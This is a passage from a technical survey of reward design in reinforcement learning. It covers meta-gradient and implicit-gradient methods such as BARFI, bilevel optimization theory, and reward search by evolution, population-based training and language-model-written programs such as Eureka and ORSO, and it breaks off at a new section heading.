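Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the state-dependent weights but dropped the meta-gradient. Their weight network scales a curiosity bonus, which is larger where the agent is worse at predicting the results of its actions. They train the network to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task return that follows. This takes one update per round and little compute. However, the correlation doesn't show that the bonus helps, because a state close to the goal precedes high returns whether or not a bonus there is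 useful.

They compared their method with five fixed weights on five small grid worlds, with 5 runs each. On the four that involved doors, keys or boxes, the agent learned faster early on and its results varied less between runs. In the fifth, a large empty room, almost every return was zero at first, so there was nothing to correlate with. The weights stayed near their starting value, and the method had no clear advantage. The agent could reduce a misleading bonus but not remove or reverse it, because the weights were limited to between 0.1 and 2.

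Researchers have also applied adaptive weights to language models, usually to balance several goals rather than to speed up a single task. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises the weight on a goal when its gradient is large and points in the same direction as those of the other goals, and reports better trade-offs than three sets of fixed weights. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a compact judge model on four rewards with a simpler rule, which moves each weight in proportion to how far that reward is from a target. This also worked better than fixed weights. Neither rule takes into account whether a reward is a good guide to some further task.

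Other methods fade the hints out without using gradients to learn a weight. *MIRA* (2026) takes hints from a language model and reduces their weight on a schedule, so that mistakes in them don't persist in the final policy. *LaGEA* (2025) applies hints from a vision-language model to a robot arm only when the robot fails, and fades them as its success rate rises. Both approaches limit how long a bad hint can do harm, but hints have the most influence early in training, when the agent has the least experience to check them against.

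## How is the reward gradient computed when the agent trains to convergence?

Computing a meta-gradient means differentiating through the agent's updates one at a time. Including only a few updates undervalues rewards whose benefits appear late, but including more takes more memory. If the agent instead trains until its policy stops changing, the final policy satisfies an equation. Differentiating that equation shows how the policy would shift under a slightly different reward, regardless of which updates led to it. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses this *implicit gradient* in a reward-design method called BARFI.

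### A blended reward and a short-sighted agent

In most of the experiments, BARFI's agent trained on

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s) + φ₂(s) r(s, a) + φ₃(s) f(s, a),

where r is the task reward, f is the designer's hint, and BARFI learns the three functions of the state. The weight φ₃ works like the one in BiPaRS, but the free term φ₁ can also add reward where neither the task nor the hint gives any.

BARFI also learns γ_φ, the discount factor that the agent uses in training. The outer problem is to choose φ, which now includes the discount, to maximize

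J(θ*(φ)) − κγ_φ,

where θ*(φ) stands for the policy parameters at the end of training and κ is a fixed weight.

Without the penalty, this objective would be the return at convergence, which doesn't depend on how fast the agent learns. A low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted, so its policy can do well on the task only if the training reward signals good actions almost immediately. In the corridor with a discount of 0.5, the reward at the goal is discounted to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ at the start. The ideal potential-based reward gives 0 for a step right and less for a step left, so the agent could still pick the better move with a discount of 0. The "subjective discount" of Sowerby and colleagues is based on the same idea.

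This penalty works only on agents that do not act on tiny differences in value, either because their estimates are noisy or because their objective also penalizes large policy parameters. A perfect learner would act on any difference, however small, at any discount above zero. Gupta and colleagues report that the learned discount fell during training on their three smaller tasks.

They also prove that a suitable reward could correct flaws in the agent's learning rule. Common policy gradient programs leave out a discount weight on later time steps, so their updates are not the gradient of any objective. At γ_φ = 0, a particular training reward makes this update exact. It equals each action's long-run task value, scaled down more for states the agent tends to reach late in the episode, which restores the missing discount weight. But this reward changes with the agent's policy and differs between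 actions, whereas the free term in the experiments depended only on the state.

### Differentiating the end point

Write U(θ, φ) for the agent's average update when its policy has parameters θ and it trains on r_φ. At the end of training,

U(θ*(φ), φ) = 0.

This holds for every φ, so the left side does not change when φ does, and its total derivative is also zero:

H (dθ*/dφ) + A = 0, and therefore dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹A.

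A is the derivative of the update with respect to φ at a fixed policy, the same quantity that LIRPG uses. H is the derivative of the update with respect to θ. A spring is a fair comparison. A is the extra force that a change in the reward applies to the policy, −H is the stiffness, and the quotient is how far the policy moves before it settles again. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the reward parameters:

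dJ/dφ = −∇J(θ*) H⁻¹A.

In the two-action task used earlier for LIRPG, the update is p(1 − p)D, where D is the difference in training reward between the good and the bad action. This is never zero at a finite logit θ, so training has no end point to differentiate. Subtracting 0.25θ from the update, as a penalty on large parameters, gives it an end point. With D = 1, the agent stops at θ = 0.84, where p = 0.70, A = 0.21 and H = −0.33. The logit would therefore rise by 0.63 per unit of D. Multiplying this by the slope of the task performance, 0.21, gives an implicit gradient of about 0.13.

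This gradient is positive only because a larger reward outweighs the penalty on θ. Without the penalty, every positive D leads to the same optimal policy, so J is flat. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend such a penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random.

### Five products instead of a matrix

For a policy with 10,000 parameters, H has 100 million entries, and inverting it takes on the order of a trillion operations. BARFI never writes H down. It replaces the inverse with a *Neumann series*, the matrix version of 1/x = 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + …, which holds for x between 0 and 2. At a maximum, H is negative, so the series applies to M = −H:

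M⁻¹ = η[I + (I − ηM) + (I − ηM)² + …],

where η is a number small enough to make the terms shrink. The calculation needs only the product of this series with the vector ∇J:

1. Estimate v = ∇J from new episodes, and set both u and a running sum to v.
2. Replace u with u − ηMu and add the result to the sum.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run five times, then multiply the sum by η.
4. Multiply the result by A.

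The product Mu is a *Hessian-vector product*. A program computes it by taking the dot product of the update with u and differentiating the resulting single number once more. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. Multiplying by A works the same way, so time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

Gupta and colleagues also built an "unrolled" BARFI, which stores every inner update and differentiates through them all. Its memory and computation grew with the number of updates, while the implicit gradient's memory use doesn't depend on that number. They don't recommend the unrolled version, although it also learned successfully on the robot task.

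Stopping after five products, however, gives too little weight to directions in which M has low curvature. The shortened series gives exactly the result of differentiating through six further updates of step size η, all starting from the final policy. In most of the experiments, η was 0.0005. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 then gets 98% of its correct weight, one with a curvature of 100 gets 26%, and one with a curvature of 10 gets 3%. In low-curvature directions, BARFI's gradient is thus close to a one-update meta-gradient, and Wu and colleagues found that short horizons do the most harm in these directions. Gupta and colleagues found that these settings usually worked in their grid world, but that doesn't show that the inverse contributed much.

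### Good hints, bad hints and a loop

BARFI begins with a warm-up in which the agent collects 30 to 150 episodes, depending on the task, and trains on the plain sum of task reward and hint. In each round after that, the agent collects three new episodes, and BARFI updates the reward once and the policy 15 times. The policy updates use stored episodes and start from the previous policy.

The first two tasks were CartPole, where the highest score is 500, and MountainCar, where an underpowered car receives a reward of 1 for reaching a hilltop. The good CartPole hint gave a reward of 5 for choosing the same action as a well-tuned controller and −1 otherwise, and the bad one reversed both signs.

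| Hint | BARFI | Simple addition | "Potential-based" baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| CartPole, bad | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| MountainCar, for pushing in the direction of motion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, for speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

With good hints, BARFI did no better than simple addition. It did better with the bad hint and the partly useful one, where its performance dropped little while simple addition failed or did much worse. These results are performance levels and do not show how much experience each agent needed. Gupta and colleagues also list no comparison with an agent trained on the task reward alone, which would show whether any of the hints helped.

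Three of the four rows in the last column don't test potential-based shaping, even though its results there look very poor. The hints in those rows depend on the action, and the guarantee of Ng and colleagues covers potentials that depend only on the state. The baseline added γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a) to the reward at each step. Over an episode, all the terms cancel except the first, which leaves −f(s, a) as the effect on the current action. The baseline therefore reversed the sign of each hint, which explains why the good CartPole hint scored 9 and the bad one 500.

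Speed depends only on the state, so the bottom row is a valid test. Its score of 0.00 is consistent with the same paper's proof that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so the agent was still in effect learning from a sparse reward.

The grid world reproduced the bicycle problem. The agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the far corner, and the hint added 50 for each visit to the centre. When the hint was simply added to the task reward, the agent learned to circle around the centre. BARFI learned a weight that penalized entering the centre, and its agent went to the goal. In a second version, the hint drew the agent back to the start when it was nearby but led it to the goal from further away. BARFI reversed the hint near the start. A single weight could not have done this without making the hint misleading near the goal.

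The researchers tested whether the method scales on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The task reward was for forward movement, and the "hint" was a penalty for using force. Every method learned with the usual penalty, but when the penalty was four times as large, only the two versions of BARFI made progress, averaged over 15 runs. The problem was easier than it looks, because BARFI had to learn only two numbers, a constant and one weight on the penalty, and the researchers kept the discount fixed. A designer who cared only about forward movement could have removed the penalty.

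Gupta and colleagues chose κ, η, the step sizes and the number of inner updates by trying several values of each, which took a lot of computation. The experiments used 15 to 16 CPU-years in total.

### If training has no single end point

The implicit gradient assumes that the agent has converged. Fifteen updates may not be enough for that, although starting from the previous policy helps if the reward has changed only slightly. A harder problem is that the agent trains on stored episodes, many of them from older policies, and the formula treats these episodes as fixed. Like the incremental meta-gradient in BiPaRS, it can therefore leave out the benefit of a reward that helps the agent explore. Training to convergence removes the short horizon but doesn't fix this problem.

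H must also have an inverse. The HalfCheetah policy was a network with 32 hidden units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the agent's behaviour. Performance is therefore constant in that direction, so H has no inverse unless a penalty on the weights removes the flatness.

Finally, the end point must be unique, or at least stable. Suppose two routes earn the same training reward but only one does well on the task. A tiny change in the reward can switch the agent from one route to the other, so J jumps and has no derivative there. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, conclude that implicit gradients are not well defined for reinforcement learning, because an agent's return lacks the convex structure that would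 guarantee a unique solution.

### Methods that avoid second derivatives

*Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) describes two families of methods that need only first derivatives, one based on a formula for the optimal policy and the other on a penalty.

The formula is available when the agent receives an entropy bonus with weight τ. The optimal policy is then unique, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/τ), where Q* is the optimal action value including the bonus. Yang and colleagues differentiate this expression directly, which gives

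∇ log π*(a|s) = [∇Q*(s, a) − ∇V*(s)]/τ,

where V* is the optimal value of the state and ∇ is the derivative with respect to φ. The derivative of Q* follows the same kind of recursion as in PGRD. One treats ∇r_φ as if it were a reward and adds up its discounted future values under π*. The calculation still involves an inverse, but Yang and colleagues prove that this one always exists when the discount is below 1.

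In the two-action task, the formula gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−D/τ)), and the slope of p with respect to D is p(1 − p)/τ. With D = 1, the slope is 0.21 when τ = 0.5 and about 0.00000004 when τ = 0.05. A weak bonus keeps the agent's behaviour close to optimal but leaves almost no gradient for improving the reward.

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends this approach to policies that cannot represent the formula exactly, for example because the network is too small. This adds an error that depends on how far the best available policy is from the formula.

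Penalty methods replace the requirement that the policy be optimal for the training reward with a penalty for falling short of the optimum. In practice, this means training two agents, one on the training reward alone and the other on the training reward plus a small share w of the task reward. The outer step then raises the training reward for whatever the second agent does more often than the first. In the two-action task with τ = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the difference in behaviour divided by w is 0.19, close to the exact slope of 0.21. With w = 1, this estimate is only 0.10. A smaller w makes the estimate more accurate, but dividing by it magnifies the noise in the comparison.

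Shen and colleagues proved that this approach converges for two forms of the penalty, one based on the policy's value and the other on errors in the equations that optimal values satisfy. Keeping the agent within δ of optimal on the training reward requires a weight on the value penalty that grows like 1/δ, and the number of outer steps grows with that weight.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) scores the policy that a fixed, finite training run returns rather than the optimal policy, so it doesn't matter whether the inner problem has several solutions. To get a gradient, the method replaces each reward with a biased coin flip that has the same average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.05 becomes +2 with probability 0.5125 and −2 otherwise. The reward parameters then affect training only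 through the coins' known probabilities, so the outer problem can use a policy gradient that treats the coin flips as actions.

This objective is closer than the others to the fixed-budget score from the first section, so it could in principle measure learning speed. But the coin flips make the agent's rewards far noisier, which is a drawback for a method meant to speed up learning. Saxena and Aggarwal designed the method for agents that must also respect safety or resource limits, and they name reward design under fixed limits as one use.

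### How much experience the search needs

Researchers usually report how many environment steps these methods need to bring the squared length of the outer gradient below a target ε. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first bound on this number for continuous states and actions, using a penalty method. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

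| Analysis | Tasks | Steps needed | Factor for halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Finite, fixed entropy bonus | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 |
| Gaur and colleagues | Continuous | 1/ε³ | 8 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Finite, fixed entropy bonus | 1/ε³ | 8 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Finite, bonus fades to zero | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 |
| Saxena and colleagues | Continuous, fixed entropy bonus | 1/ε² | 4 |
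| Saxena and Aggarwal | Continuous states, with constraints | 1/ε⁸ | 256 |

To solve the original problem instead of the one with the entropy bonus, Zeng and colleagues (fourth row) slowly reduce the bonus toward zero while updating the reward, two policies and their value estimates together. In their experiments, keeping the bonus fixed generally led to worse solutions of the original problem.

A small outer gradient means that no slight change to the reward would help much, but the reward may not be the best one. Even a useless reward has a small gradient if it lies in a flat region. The bounds cover the experience used to find a reward, but not how quickly a new agent would learn from it.

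Most of these proofs rely on the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the distance from the best achievable value. This prevents the agent from getting stuck on a plateau far from the optimum. The two-action agent violates the condition when it is almost certain to choose the bad action, as happened with BiPaRS when its weight changed too slowly. Saxena and colleagues need the condition only for the agent's own problem, while Gaur and colleagues need it for a mixture of the inner and outer objectives.

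Zeng and colleagues explain that the condition follows for finite tasks if the agent has some chance of starting in every state and the policy never makes any action too unlikely. In the corridor, that would mean sometimes starting the agent right next to the goal. The analyses by Yang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues also assume that the agent can start anywhere. This assumption removes the long search for the first reward, which is the main reason for designing a faster reward.

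Assumptions about H remain even when the algorithm never computes it. Zeng and colleagues assume that H is invertible for every policy and every weight on the entropy bonus, including zero. This assumption fails even in the two-action task, where the curvature is zero if there is no bonus and the agent chooses at random. Saxena and colleagues assume invertibility only at the solution the agent reaches, since otherwise its response to a new reward "may jump or bifurcate". This is a much weaker assumption, but the flat directions of the HalfCheetah network would still violate it.

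Gaur and colleagues point out that most earlier theory covers finite tables, while the experiments use neural networks. Their bound and that of Saxena and colleagues both allow a neural critic, but include an approximation error that more experience does not remove. Both also assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition without proving it for deep policies. Researchers have nevertheless run such methods well outside the proven cases. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on Atari games and simulated robots, and Zeng and colleagues used theirs to train a small language model to write cheerful tweets.

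## Can good training rewards be found by search instead of gradients?

Gradient methods have to work out how an agent's policy responds to a small change in the reward. A designer can skip that calculation by training agents on several different rewards and seeing which agent does best. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Propose K training rewards.
2. Train a new agent on each one for T steps.
3. Score every agent on the task reward, or on some other measure of success at the task.
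4. Use the scores to propose K new rewards, and repeat for N rounds.

The loop takes K × N × T steps of experience. With 16 candidates, 5 rounds and 10 million steps per agent, that is 800 million steps. If the winning reward then halves the experience a new agent needs, it saves 5 million steps per agent, so it takes 160 new agents to save as much experience as the search used. Training three agents per candidate to average out random variation between runs raises that to 480. The comparison changes if agents never learn the task from the task reward alone, because extra training then can't replace the search.

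The exhaustive search in Hungry-Thirsty was the simplest version of this loop, testing all 3,240 candidates in one round. Later methods use the results so far to choose what to try next.

### Evolving programs and weights

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Hungry-Thirsty with genetic programming, which makes new programs by altering and recombining the ones that scored well. Each program computed a reward from facts about the agent's state. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best program beat the winner of the exhaustive search, which had tried only a coarse grid of values. Adding the agent's position as an input held the search back for about ten generations but led to a slightly better reward. Adding up to four inputs of random numbers slowed progress relatively little, so the designer did not have to know in advance which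 inputs mattered.

In a fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), Niekum, Barto and Spector suggested that search might be especially useful in varied environments, in environments that change over time, and for agents with short lifetimes. According to W. Langdon's bibliography entry for the paper, the gains were slight in unchanging environments and larger in changing ones and for short-lived agents.

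*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied reward search to simulated robots. The standard rewards for these robots add up several terms, such as speed and energy use, and the paper's system, AutoRL, searched for better weights on those terms. It chose new weights with a statistical model of earlier results rather than by mutation, despite the word "Evolving" in the title. AutoRL trained up to 1,000 agents per task, 100 at a time, so a full search took about ten times as long as one training run. With the learning algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic), each agent trained for 2 million steps, so 1,000 agents used 2 billion.

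Faust and colleagues compared tuning the reward with spending the same budget on tuning the learning settings, such as the learning rate, with the reward fixed. Both methods could pick the best of many runs, which makes the comparison fairer than one with an untuned baseline. When the score was distance travelled or height reached, tuning the reward worked better on all four tasks with SAC and on two of the four with PPO. The largest gain was 489%, for SAC on a simulated humanoid.

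But AutoRL scored the trained policies, not how fast they learned. In three of the eight tests with these scores, its agents learned more slowly than the others and peaked very late in training. Faust and colleagues suspect the other agents got stuck on mediocre behaviour that AutoRL's agents escaped.

### Changing the rewards during training

Training a new agent for each candidate reward discards what earlier agents learned. *Population-based training* avoids this by changing the rewards of agents that are already partly trained. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used it for Capture the Flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*, where two teams try to steal each other's flag. Each player takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute game, and agents rewarded only for the final result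 learned nothing.

The researchers trained 30 agents, each with its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. They set the initial sign of each reward by hand and its size at random. From time to time, the system compared one agent with another. If the first agent's estimated chance of winning was too low, it copied the other's policy, reward table and learning settings. Each copied reward then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, and the agent had to play 1,000 games before the next change.

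Every agent trained for 2 billion steps, or about 450,000 games, for a total of 60 billion steps across the population. The basic loop could have tested only 30 reward tables with that much experience. Here, each agent had up to about 450 chances to change its table.

The saving has drawbacks. An agent's win rate depends on the policy it inherited as well as on its current rewards, and 1,000 games are only about 0.2% of its training. The selection may therefore favour rewards that help soon, much as a short-horizon meta-gradient does. The final table also comes from a skilled agent and might not suit one that is just starting to learn.

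The trained agents beat strong human players, with a team of two agents capturing an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. Agents that learned from the game's standard points, such as 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up, levelled off below strong humans. But the evolved agents also had a new memory architecture and learning settings that changed along with the rewards, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of the reward search alone. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the agents' performance to the combination of these changes.

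### Eureka: a language model writes the reward

AutoRL could only reweight terms that a person had already written. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write the whole reward as a Python program. One run of Eureka works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward code, and writes 16 reward programs.
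2. PPO trains an agent on each program that runs without errors.
3. Eureka scores the agents on the task measure and keeps the best program.
4. It also lists the value of every term in that program, alongside the task score, at several points during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the best program and this list, and writes 16 revised programs.

Eureka runs five rounds of search and repeats the whole search five times from scratch, so it trains up to 400 agents per task. This is feasible because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs many copies of the environment in parallel on graphics processors.

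The paper prints one of the rewards, which is for turning an object in a robot hand. The first version added a term equal to the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which rewarded the hand for staying away from the object. A later version replaced that term with exp(−10 × distance), which is highest when the finger touches the object. It also made the rotation term steeper and added a penalty for spinning too fast.

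Both the feedback and the repeated rounds helped. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the task score without the values of the separate terms, the average result on nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs did better than a single round of 32.

Eureka was tested on 29 tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 in which two robot hands manipulate objects. According to the abstract, its rewards outperformed those written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it corresponds to 24 of the 29 tasks, and in the detailed results 24 is the number on which Eureka did better or about equally well: all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the other 20.

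The test was biased in both directions. The benchmark's developers had tuned the PPO settings for the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Eureka had the advantage of trying hundreds of programs against the same measure used in the final comparison. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward, which at least kept lucky runs during the search from inflating the final scores.

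Each of those agents was scored by its best checkpoint out of ten. This measures performance within a fixed budget, so it reflects learning speed only if the budget is tight.

Eureka could also start from a human-written reward instead of the first round. On the tasks tested, this gave better results than either the human reward or Eureka alone, even when the human reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at turning them into a reward.

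Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated hand that spins a pen, needed two-stage training as well as a good reward. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random positions and then trained on the spinning sequence, with the same Eureka reward in both stages. An agent that trained on the spinning sequence from the start could not complete a single cycle.

### More information from each training run

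Since 2023, much of the work on Eureka-style search has tried to get more out of each training run, because runs take a lot of compute. Duplicate rewards may waste some of that compute. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) shows examples in which Eureka wrote several programs in the same round that differed in wording but gave identical rewards. Training on a duplicate has some use as a second random seed for the same reward, but a designer would rather choose when to run one.

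Eureka also builds each round on only the best program from the round before, so it can get stuck improving a mediocre idea. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every program in a tree, where each branch records a series of revisions. To decide which program to revise next, they add up

normalized score + λ [√(2 log(N + 1)/n) + self-rating].

The score reflects how well the program and its descendants did, n is the number of times the search has visited the program, and N is the same count for its parent. The weight λ falls steadily during the search. For example, suppose the parent has 10 visits and we ignore the self-rating. With λ = 0.5, a program with a score of 0.4 and one visit gets 1.49, and a program with a score of 0.8 and five visits gets 1.29, so the search picks the weaker but less explored program. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.62 and 0.90, so it picks the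 stronger one.

The self-rating is the language model's estimate of how likely a reward is to produce an expert policy. It matters most early in the search, when nearly every agent may score zero, so the task measure can't separate good rewards from bad ones. An agent in the long corridor has the same problem, but a language model can use knowledge from outside the task.

The model then revises the program in one of five ways: changing the terms, changing their weights, borrowing terms from other successful programs, reasoning from the history of the branch, or writing something deliberately different. On 17 robot control tasks, Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier language-model methods, including Eureka.

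*MLREF* (2026) reuses successful parts of earlier rewards as modules. Researchers now try to give competing methods equal numbers of training runs, and in MLREF's experiments, Eureka and RF-Agent each get about 80, while MLREF gets 81 (three searches of nine rounds, with three variants per round). Five new agents then train on the final reward, as in Eureka's own tests.

Comparisons with human-written rewards may now be less informative. Ma and colleagues argued that GPT-4 was unlikely to know much about their tasks, because both benchmarks appeared around or after its training cutoff. *MLREF* uses a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with Eureka's environment settings. The benchmarks' human-written rewards and Eureka's programs have now been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on good solutions.

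Eureka's feedback also depends on a numerical task measure, as *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out. *REvolve* (2024) instead uses human judgements as the score, for example in simulated driving. *RDA* (2026) keeps the language-model loop but analyses images of the agent's behaviour to find which part of a task it fails at. Neither kind of feedback reduces the number of agents to train in each round, but a better diagnosis could reduce the number of rounds.

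*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that revises a robot's control code after each attempt. Each revision requires one trial instead of a full training run. According to the paper, this approach reaches a lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Dividing a fixed training budget

Eureka gives every candidate reward a full training run, even one that looks hopeless early on. A classic alternative is *successive halving*, which *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as repeatedly dropping the worse half of the candidates and doubling the resources for the rest. A designer with 16 rewards could train with each one for 1/16 of a run, then continue with the best eight for another 1/8 each, the best four for another 1/4 each and the best two for another 1/2 each. This takes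 the equivalent of four full runs instead of 16, and each of the two finalists has completed 15/16 of its run.

The search may drop a good reward too soon. The same paper notes that learning curves for one method on one task can vary widely between random seeds, so a good reward may perform poorly early on because of an unlucky seed.

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) makes the decision more gradual. It treats candidate rewards like slot machines with unknown payouts, which have to be tried out without spending too much training on bad ones. GPT-4 writes the rewards, and each gets its own agent. ORSO then repeatedly picks one agent, trains it for a hundredth of a normal run and measures its task reward. The selection rule that worked best, D³RB, is designed to keep the agents' accumulated shortfalls from the optimal score about equal. An agent with a bad reward builds up a large shortfall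 quickly, so it gets little further training.

The researchers tested ORSO on six control tasks, with 4, 8 or 16 candidate rewards at a time and budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 normal training runs. At the largest budget, ORSO's task reward was on average 56% higher than that of a uniform search, which gave each candidate the same amount of training. ORSO also did better on average than human-written rewards once the budget reached 10 runs. With one graphics processor, it matched the human-written rewards about as quickly as the uniform search did with up to eight.

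Simple rules, such as usually training the current best candidate and sometimes a random one, also did much better than the uniform search. D³RB, the more careful rule, became important with larger sets. On one task with 48 and 96 candidates, it consistently found an effective reward, while the greedier rules did so less reliably.

Part of ORSO's advantage over human-written rewards could come from extra training, because the basic algorithm lets the leading agent train for longer than one normal run. The uniform search is the better comparison because it had the same total budget.

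Zhang, Hong and colleagues also prove a bound on ORSO's losses, but the proof assumes that one candidate's accumulated task reward is always at least as high as every other candidate's. This rules out a case they warn about, in which one reward leads early and then stalls while another overtakes it. A slow start is itself a defect for a designer who wants fast learning, so early elimination does more harm when the goal is the best final policy, as with the AutoRL candidates that improved late.

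*LLM-ALSO* (2026), a method for teams of agents, can change its shaping reward during training. At checkpoints, a language model proposes new shaping rewards, short trial branches test them, and the main agents switch to a proposal if it does well. All the candidates are potential-based. The published learning curve covers only the main line of training, so a fair count of experience would have to add the trial branches.

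### Spreading a language model's reward over its tokens

Search can also tune the rewards that train language models. Usually, a reward model fitted to people's preferences gives a complete response a single score, which the language model receives at the last *token* (a word or piece of a word). In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) spread this score over all the tokens.

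The first step is to estimate how much each token contributed to the response's score. One way to do this, SHAP, hides different combinations of tokens and averages the change in the score. In the paper's toy example, "I like apples" has a score of 2.1, and the three words contribute about 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. A softmax function, which makes every share positive, converts these contributions into shares of 21%, 29% and 50%. If the method divides 80% of the score this way and gives the remaining 20% to the last word, the words receive about 0.36, 0.48 and 1.26, which still add up to 2.1. Since the training doesn't discount later rewards, every complete response keeps its original total.

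Koo and colleagues used *Bayesian optimization* to choose the weights for SHAP, for a similar method called LIME, for the reward model's internal attention scores and for the original reward at the end. The weights had to add up to 1. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the weights tried so far and uses it to pick new weights with a good predicted chance of improvement. The search ran for 25 trials, and the first five used weights spread evenly over the possible range. In each trial, they trained the language model with PPO on 80 prompts and measured the average reward-model score on separate validation prompts. They then used the best weights to train a new model.

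The table shows results on two datasets of conversations, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers after reinforcement learning to its answers before.

| Token scores | Weights | HH-RLHF, reward | HH-RLHF, win rate | UltraFeedback, reward | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | Fixed | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
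| SHAP | Fixed | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| SHAP | Searched | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% |
| LIME | Fixed | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| LIME | Searched | 6.26 | 57.6% | 4.37 | 56.7% |
| SHAP and LIME | Searched | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| All three | Searched | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

SHAP and LIME together gave the highest reward on both datasets. The table has no fixed-weight version of that pair, so the gain may come from combining them rather than from searching for the weights. Where a direct comparison is possible, the search raised the reward on HH-RLHF and lowered it on UltraFeedback.

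Adding attention as a third source made the results worse. A perfect search could have set attention's weight to zero, so 25 trials were evidently too few for four weights, as Koo and colleagues acknowledge. The trials were also hard to compare because, to save computation, each one continued from the best model so far. Later weights could therefore score higher just because the model had trained longer.

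Most of the evidence on learning speed comes from the fixed weights. With these, the reward rose early in training, and the critic's errors were much smaller than with the original reward. Speed here is measured in training steps, not computing time, which also includes the many extra calls to the reward model that SHAP needs.

### Search or gradients?

The searches differ enormously in cost.

| Search | What it varies | Training per search | Outer score |
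|---|---|---|---|
| Faust and colleagues | Weights on reward terms | Up to 1,000 runs | Distance, height or standard return |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | 13 event rewards | 30 very long runs | Chance of winning |
| Ma and colleagues | A whole program | Up to 400 runs | Task measure |
| Zhang, Hong and colleagues | Choice among programs | Equivalent of 5 to 15 runs | Task reward |
| Koo and colleagues | 2 to 4 weights | 25 short trials and a final run | Validation reward |

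A gradient method such as LIRPG trains its reward in a single run, because each update gives a direction for every reward parameter at once. A training run in a search returns only one score, so blind search over all the parameters of a neural network is hopeless. Searches over plain numbers are therefore limited to a few of them, while Eureka relies on knowledge already in the language model. But gradient methods also require a search for good settings, which takes additional runs. Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings per Atari game for LIRPG, more than ORSO's largest budget.

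But search doesn't need a differentiable learner or reward, so the reward program can contain thresholds and if-statements, and the learner can be any algorithm. Each agent also collects its own experience under its own reward, so the score includes any benefit from better exploration, which the implicit gradient in BARFI can miss. A search could measure speed directly by scoring rewards on the number of steps an agent takes to reach a target. Most of the searches above instead score how good the policy gets, so they provide less evidence about speed than they could.

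Search also tends to produce rewards that people can read, such as a short program or a list of weights. A reader could have spotted the reversed distance term in Eureka's first draft, but a similar error would be far harder to find in the weights of LIRPG's reward network. The explanation that comes with a program is less reliable than the code. Gao and colleagues found that a language model's stated design idea can fail to match the code it writes, especially after it has fixed an error, so RF-Agent includes a step that makes the two match again.

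## What is the smallest reward change that makes a chosen policy optimal?

If a designer knows the environment and has already chosen a policy for the agent, a solver can compute a suitable reward directly, without training hundreds of agents. Many rewards make the policy optimal, and in one line of work, the solver finds the one closest to the original reward. This makes sense if changes are expensive, as when a company pays people to behave differently.

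### The constraints

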